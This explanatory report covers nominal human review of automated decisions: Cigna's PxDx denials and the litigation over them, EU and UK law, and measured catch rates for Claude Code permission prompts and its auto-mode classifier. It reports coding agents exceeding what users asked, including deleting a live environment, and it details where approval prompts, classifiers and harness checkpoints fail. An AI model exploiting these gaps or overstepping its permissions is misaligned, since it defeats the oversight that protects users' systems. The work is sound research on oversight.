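Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening. It said the review happens after treatment, so it does not prevent anyone from getting care. It also said patients who used a provider in its network should not receive a bill if Cigna refuses to pay.

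The company also says in its fact sheet that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims in the system, about 5 million claims passed through it in two months, which is plausible for a company that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. But the complaint is about how doctors handled the other 6%. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputed that the system was built to speed up payment. "They were paying all these claims before," he told ProPublica. "Then they weren't."

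Cigna has consistently denied that PxDx is AI. Its fact sheet describes PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. The claim about AI is convincing, because looking up a pair of codes on a fixed list requires no learning or prediction. The claim about algorithms is much harder to accept, since a fixed rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. In its answer to the California lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again rejected the word "algorithm" but admitted using PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary".

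How the software works makes little difference to the doctor at the end of the queue, who can approve a lookup table's output without reading it as easily as a language model's. Whether the software counts as AI matters more in law, because some statutes cover only AI and others cover any software.

Cigna also compares PxDx with the way Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, handles claims with unsuitable codes. ProPublica points out that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims without rejecting them on medical grounds. An insurer can return a badly coded bill as a clerical matter, but many states require a doctor's review before it refuses to pay for care as medically unnecessary, which is why Cigna needed doctors.

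Cigna's best argument is that doctors had already exercised their judgement when they wrote the coverage policies. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side sets out its case, Cigna says its medical directors could rely on policies built from peer-reviewed research. It says the directors saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and approved the denial if they agreed. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure in the filing.

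This argument has some merit. If research shows that a test is useless for a given diagnosis, a doctor need not work that out again for every patient. But a general policy can't account for what is unusual about one patient, or for a wrong code typed by a doctor's office. An individual review is supposed to catch these cases, which requires more information than the codes.

### What the court has decided in Kisting-Leung

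Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other Cigna members sued in July 2023, four months after the ProPublica report. Healthcare Dive reported that congressional and state investigations had also begun. Most of the lawsuit falls under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires plan administrators to follow a plan's terms. The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

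Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its doctors made the decisions because they used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that a plan promising a medical director's decision does not let an algorithm decide while the director merely "pushes the button". He held this even assuming he should defer to Cigna's interpretation.

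Drozd was also not persuaded that Cigna had complied with a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that, on the plaintiffs' account, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds per request.

The qualification matters because a judge deciding this kind of motion generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The table separates the points of law Drozd has ruled on from the facts that are still undecided.

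| Question | Position by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does a medical director's click satisfy these plan terms? | No, Drozd ruled in March 2025 |
| Did the plaintiffs show that their plans covered the treatments? | No, so he dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits |
| Did Cigna's doctors really review claims as the plaintiffs describe? | Undecided |
| Can the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone PxDx affected? | Undecided |

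Kisting-Leung gave the case its name, but PxDx did not process her claim. Cigna produced a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that it had sent no such letters to her or two other plaintiffs. The three offered no evidence against this, so Drozd found that they could not challenge the use of PxDx. He gave them permission to amend their complaint, but they did not. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that patients in similar lawsuits also struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved, because they can rarely see how an insurer handled their claims.

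The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, names only two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses and documents.

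A comparable case against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that the plaintiffs say the company used to cut off care for older patients. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the lawsuit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. In both cases, the courts have allowed patients to investigate the review behind the signature, which is a real burden for the insurers, but neither company has lost at trial.

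### When a signature counts as a decision

Drozd's ruling depends on what particular plans promised and on one state's statute. A plan that promised only "review under our policies" might have led to a different result. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more generally. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" gives organisations an obvious reason to add a person.

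The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement was much more than symbolic.

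Under these tests, a signature counts as a decision when what the person saw could have changed the outcome. A doctor who never opened a Cigna patient's file would have signed the denial even if the file had contained conclusive proof that the patient needed the medical test. A bank clerk who reads each file before agreeing with the computer has made a decision, even if the clerk agrees 99 times out of 100.

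As with coding agents' permission prompts, a high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself that reviewers are approving decisions without checking them. Review time is better evidence, at least when it is extremely short, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the file may still defer to the machine.

### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

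Sometimes one company calculates a result and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives banks and other clients a score predicting how likely a person is to repay a debt. After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. It told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

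According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German court that heard OQ's case saw a gap in this arrangement that would leave a person refused a loan unable to get an explanation. If only the lender decides, SCHUFA has no duty to explain an automated decision because it has not made one. The lender can't explain the score either, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated individual decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The court's press summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the test as whether clients give the score "a determining role". Such scoring is prohibited in principle, unless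 it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal. If the employee nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA has already made the automated decision by producing that score. The ruling gives companies that supply scores a reason to care how their clients use them, which they would not have if every later human signature counted as a new decision.

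The ruling sets no percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score, and it doesn't specify how much review by a lender would be enough. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. An agency whose clients do weigh other evidence could argue that its scores are only advice. It would need to know how often those clients depart from the score, and would probably have to get that information from them.

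### The UK test of meaningful involvement

UK law treats a decision with only a nominal human reviewer as solely automated. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

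The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what does and does not count. A lender who signs whatever credit-scoring software recommends would probably fail the test. It is less clear whether a lender who first reads a one-page summary written by the same software would pass.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The new law generally permits solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these would apply to a British version of PxDx because it processes diagnoses. But a British lender may gain little from a nominal reviewer, because it can automate the decision openly and assign its trained staff to the cases that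 people contest.

That arrangement works only if people contest wrong decisions, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal. Someone who doesn't know that a decision was wrong has no reason to ask for a person to review it.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the review as well as its result. It applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

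- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a particular check before anyone acts on a system's output.

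Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

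These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU adopted amendments that year that postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a bank whose human reviewer is only nominal faces legal risk mainly under the GDPR.

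Under Article 26, a company would find it hard to defend using a reviewer who lacks the authority to refuse or the time to read, so compliance includes planning reviewers' capacity. But neither article sets a minimum review time or a catch rate. Green's objection to earlier policies still applies, because telling people about automation bias does not mean they can resist it. A company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and keep every log without finding out how many errors they miss.

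The Act might not have covered PxDx either. Its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which is how Cigna describes its software. In health insurance, the high-risk list covers assessing and pricing the risk of insuring someone but does not mention refusing a claim. A private insurer that batch-signed denials from a lookup table could therefore fall outside both articles, although its patients would be no better off than if a neural network had chosen which claims to deny.

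### State laws on insurers' reviews

California's lawmakers avoided this problem with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers the use of an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains nothing by arguing that its software isn't AI. Such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

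The most useful part of SB 1120 is its list of what the professional must consider. The older California statute in the Cigna lawsuit specifies who may deny care but gives much less detail on what that person must look at, so Cigna could argue that a doctor had made the denials. Under SB 1120, a doctor who saw only a pair of codes would have trouble showing that they had considered the patient's history. SB 1120 was not yet in force at the time of the 2022 denials.

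Arizona's HB 2175 followed in 2025 and has applied since 1 July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for prior approval as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review it individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The word "individually" seems aimed at batch sign-offs, and "any other source" would cover a lookup table, a language model or a nurse's note.

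Neither law specifies how long a review should take. A director who opened each file for 15 seconds could claim compliance, and a regulator would have to show from the logs that this was too short to consider anything. The laws also don't apply to every plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer such as Cigna only to administer the plan. ERISA generally prevents state insurance law from applying to these self-funded plans, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

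### Who bears the blame

The term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to reviewers, comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on confusing instruments and automation.

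The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this pattern. A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. US accident investigators criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

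Blame can also shift from people to the AI. Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, in *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), studied pairs of people who chatted with the help of AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their human partner. A chat between strangers is very different from a fatal crash or a refused medical claim, so the study does not refute Elish. But it suggests that humans do not always absorb the blame, and an organisation may find it just as convenient to blame the software.

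A more basic objection is that Elish was concerned with people who had little control, whereas a medical director at Cigna is a licensed professional who could have opened the file or refused to sign. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials in a month knows they have not read them, so it seems fair to hold that doctor partly responsible. But Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and a director who spent two minutes on each claim would have fallen behind immediately. The company set the pace, so it should bear most of the responsibility.

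So far, the law has mostly placed responsibility on the organisation rather than the individual reviewer. The defendants in Kisting-Leung are Cigna companies, not their doctors, and the GDPR and Article 26 of the AI Act likewise place their duties on the organisation. Under rules like these, a nominal reviewer gives the organisation little protection once somebody examines what the reviewer did. The organisation's records can also become evidence against it, and Cigna's spreadsheets supplied much of the evidence in its case. A nominal reviewer may still protect the organisation in practice, because most people never appeal or sue, and those who do must first find out how it handled their case.

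The protection is much stronger where the law puts the duty on the individual who signs. Lawyers are personally responsible for their court filings, so in the Butler Snow case the judge punished three lawyers but found that the firm, which had a written policy, had acted reasonably. Employees in such roles should be particularly wary of signing anything they haven't had time to read, because their employer may defend itself by showing that they were supposed to read it.

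## How often people catch a dangerous command in Claude Code

Cigna's doctors probably caught very few wrongful denials, but nobody has published a count. Anthropic has measured how often people catch dangerous commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. In an experiment it published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run one clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

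### What a permission prompt shows

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent wants to test a project's code. The prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The user can choose "Yes", "No", or "Yes, and don't ask again", which applies to commands that begin the same way. Some prompts also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", after which the automated check reviews actions instead of the user.

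A plain "No" normally ends the agent's turn, so the agent can't immediately try another route. If the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. The refused command does not run in either case, so the main uncertainty is whether the user recognises the danger.

A dangerous command can be difficult to recognise from the approval prompt alone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analysed, 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Richer information, such as a preview of the changes, usually comes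 with file edits and plans.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than in their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

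With this many testers, chance can't explain such a low catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 16%.

The automated check is a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. In March 2026 Anthropic explained that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Each action first goes through a quick filter that tends towards blocking, and the model reasons only about the actions the filter flags. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

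The 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. The August announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the experiment. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

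Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. The testers rejected the dangerous command more than four times as often, which suggests that some of them noticed something wrong, although the two groups may differ.

### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are derived by subtraction.

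| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 937, so adding a human review of each command would have stopped six more. The other 110 would have got past both.

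A reviewer who catches few dangerous commands can still be useful if they catch ones the software misses. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16, but they refused fewer than half that many. The most likely reason is that the commands the classifier missed also looked less dangerous to people. The announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't check this.

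The experiment also gave the testers little chance to use their main advantage, which is knowing what they want the agent to do. It used commands that are dangerous in almost any project, so it tested whether people were reading but gave little evidence of how well they judge borderline cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning it to overwrite the project's history, and the user is better placed than any classifier to know that.

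### Why attention falls

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence so far of approval fatigue because it measures missed dangers directly, unlike the code-review records that Yu and colleagues studied.

The fall may not be entirely due to fatigue. The announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

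Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have caught about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still missed the other 874. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore do little unless the first few reviews also improved.

Users seem far more willing to reject a plan than a command. When Claude Code drafts a plan for approval before editing any code, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic contrasts this with the 3% of permission prompts that users reject, and suggests that many people approve commands by reflex.

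The contrast shows that users will push back when they have something to say, but it is weak evidence of how well they notice danger. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the option to reject a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who wants a different code library or a simpler design will choose it even if the plan is safe. Users rarely have such preferences about a command like `npm test`. Plans may also contain more real problems than commands do, in which case a careful user should reject more of them.

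Still, a plan is probably easier to review. It describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it once per task, whereas they may have to review dozens of commands. The 39% figure doesn't distinguish the effect of a clearer explanation from that of users' design preferences.

The overall approval rate reported by Anthropic rose from 93% in March to 97% in August. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved a refusal.

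### How users remove the review themselves

Many dangerous commands would never reach a person, because users have written rules that let Claude Code run some commands without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule. Anthropic says that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows only a project's tests, but others allow almost anything. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run nearly any instruction. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of all active users had given the agent close to unlimited permission; in the second, about a quarter had.

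Choosing "don't ask again" for a command has a similar effect. This saves a rule for future sessions in the same project, so one click can remove a prompt for months. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either done this for a Bash command or used "bypass permissions", a mode that turns off nearly all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

These choices reduce reach. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, and users review every command in the three-quarters of sessions that don't start in bypass mode, reach is 0.75. If users also match the testers' catch rate of 0.136 and stop every dangerous command they catch, they would stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. Standing permissions in those three-quarters of sessions would lower this further.

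Anthropic recommends using bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, only in an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage. Users who follow that advice take little risk and have less need of a reviewer. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that 80 of its 290 reports involved users who had approved everything automatically, so not everyone follows it.

Experience doesn't seem to make people want more approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that constant clicking cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save.

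Without the classifier, people who have switched off the prompts would realistically have no review. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions while it is on, so the classifier checks commands those users had stopped reviewing. The experiment therefore understates the case for auto mode, because its testers had to answer every prompt and many real users don't.

### Serious harm in real sessions

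Anthropic also looked at real use from May to June 2026. It had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. The model scored how severe any harm was from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

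Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm, and the systems flagged all of them, along with 937 harmless sessions in manual mode and 2,562 in auto mode. The rate would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. The real bias could favour either mode, and Anthropic has not published the counts needed to check.

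Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a mistake can reach severity 7, so they would look worse even if people reviewed actions as well as the classifier does.

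The grading adds more uncertainty because a model has to infer from a transcript what the user wanted, which is the kind of judgement the classifier got wrong in March. If the grader makes similar mistakes, it may miss some of the harm that the classifier let through. The production figures come from real work and support the experiment's findings, but they are much weaker evidence.

### Whether 13.6% applies to ordinary work

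Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer the classifier. It says in its announcement that auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours, and that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic also designed the test and chose to publish it. But it published the raw counts, and the classifier would still be ahead if the testers had caught five times as many commands, so a modest bias could not reverse the result.

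The testers probably read commands less carefully than they would at work, because they had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the rate in ordinary work could be well above or below 13.6%.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

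Several differences could explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third contained something objectionable, whereas Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command among many good ones. Yan's participants may also have approved some actions because they liked them, as a traveller might like a lounge pass they had not asked for. The 59.6% therefore does not measure how often people catch dangerous actions, but it does suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human performance.

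Yan's results also show that a correct warning may not be enough. For another 44 participants, a model approved 8 of the actions itself and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. The participants still approved those 7 actions 46% of the time. The prompts did not advise them to refuse, so a clearer warning might have helped.

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers appeared to be. Of 107 practitioners who answered survey questions on permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers were a different group, but if nearly half of them had read the prompt carefully, more than 13.6% should have refused a clearly dangerous command.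 Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or they can read a command without understanding what it will do.

Willison, who follows coding agents closely, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also noted that the classifier would still have missed 11% of the dangerous commands. It may be a much better reviewer than a distracted person and still be inadequate as the only protection for a production database.

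### How developers oversee agents in practice

Many developers focus on planning an agent's work and checking the result, and pay less attention to the steps in between. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered what the developer did before, during and after the agent's work.

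The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones. They watched it work, though only rarely, and they reviewed the output when it had finished. One developer said of the agent's work, "I don't care what it does in between." Another found that a running agent was hard to put back on track, and preferred to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

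Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. An agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch, and the developer can check the result soon afterwards. The developers put effort into planning and routinely revised plans, which saved them from repairing the code later. This may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans.

The final review was often incomplete too. Developers used four shortcuts:

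- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

The last of these is the hardest to defend, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to notice its mistakes. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of serious work.

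A coding agent can run a dangerous command between the plan and the final review. The command may delete a database or send out a password but leave the finished code looking normal, so the damage is done before the developer opens that code. Reading code carefully doesn't seem to make people much more careful about commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

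Even among developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

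Both studies rely on what developers said about themselves. Twelve of the 17 people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft, and most had generous access to AI tools. The interviews also predate auto mode and concern small tasks. Agents now often work for hours, which gives people more to watch and makes a mistake in the middle of a task harder to notice.

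### Anthropic's advice on production changes

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in most settings. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and warns in its documentation that auto mode does not replace review on sensitive operations.

This advice is compatible with the experiment, in which the testers added only six catches to the classifier's 937, because it concerns a different kind of review. The testers were answering routine prompts about work they did not care about. An engineer about to change a live database knows that the next command matters and what it is supposed to do. In March, Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

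Kunsman's reasoning at Gusto is similar. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be, because "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". But when he leaves auto mode, he replaces the classifier's judgement with his own, and he would need to catch at least 89% of dangerous commands to match the classifier's result in the experiment.

A person does more good as an addition to the classifier. If a careful engineer caught half of the dangerous commands the classifier missed, the two together would stop about 94% of all dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. If the engineer did no better than the testers, who caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the total would rise by about half a percentage point. Anthropic's advice is sensible but untested, because it has not published a catch rate for people who review only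 a few high-stakes commands.

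## What the cases share, and the controls that stop an action in time

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw every dangerous command before approving it, so closer reading could have prevented most of the mistakes. It would have changed little at Kenwood, where the safety staff were right, or at Amazon, where no second person looked. The table compares the six cases described so far, and its last column is a judgement about what would probably have changed the outcome.

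| Case | Where the judgement sat | What failed | Who first stopped or exposed the problem | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte and the law firms | Staff preparing the work | Catch rate at Deloitte, reach at Butler Snow | An outside academic and opposing lawyers | A gate before delivery that requires a copy of each cited source |
| Kenwood | District safety staff | Stopping rate | The safety staff, within two minutes | Alerts held until validated, and a binding cancellation |
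| GPT-4o | Expert testers | Stopping rate | Users, after the launch | A named person with written grounds to block |
| Amazon and xAI | One engineer or employee | Reach | Users at xAI, and failures in service at Amazon | A gate that the system enforces, and narrower permissions |
| Cigna | Doctors signing batches | Catch rate | Reporters and former staff | No denial until a doctor has opened the file |
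| Claude Code | The user at a permission prompt | Catch rate | An automated classifier | Automatic blocking and least privilege, with fewer prompts |

In all six cases, the action could go ahead without anyone having to show that the review had worked. Deloitte could deliver its report without recording who had looked up each source. The resource officer at Kenwood could call the precinct without checking whether the alert was still open.

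### Where another reviewer would have helped

A second reader would probably have stopped the February change to Grok's prompt and Kiro's deletion of a live environment.

Adding more people would not, on its own, have fixed the review process in any of these cases. At Kenwood, sending the alert to more people would only have increased the number who could call the police by mistake. More testers at OpenAI would have strengthened the doubts without giving anyone the power to act on them. Another doctor at Cigna would have helped only if the company had also let its doctors take more time.

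Adding a second approver to Claude Code would have helped a little. If two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers had checked each command independently, they would have caught about 25% of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.864²), compared with the classifier's 89%. The 25% figure is optimistic, because two people reading the same prompt tend to miss the same things.

### Gates that the system enforces

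A gate for a production change could work like this:

1. An agent or employee submits the exact change, and the system stores it without running it.
2. A different person opens the change under their own login and approves or refuses it.
3. Before running the change, the system looks for an approval that matches the stored version. If it finds none, or if anyone has edited the change since, it does nothing.

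xAI's review rule for prompts lacked the third step, so it was not a gate.

The location of the approval gate also matters. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's "harness", the software that turns a model's output into actions. The harness can include approval checkpoints, but these cover only what passes through it. An agent that can reach a database by another route can bypass them, so a gate in the database service itself is harder to avoid. This is expert analysis that Reid and colleagues did not test in an experiment.

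Hospitals have tested controls similar to a gate. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops from hard stops. A clinician can usually clear a soft stop by acknowledging it, while a hard stop blocks the order or allows it only after a significant step, such as consulting a pharmacist. By that definition, a coding agent's permission prompt is close to a soft stop, because one click clears it.

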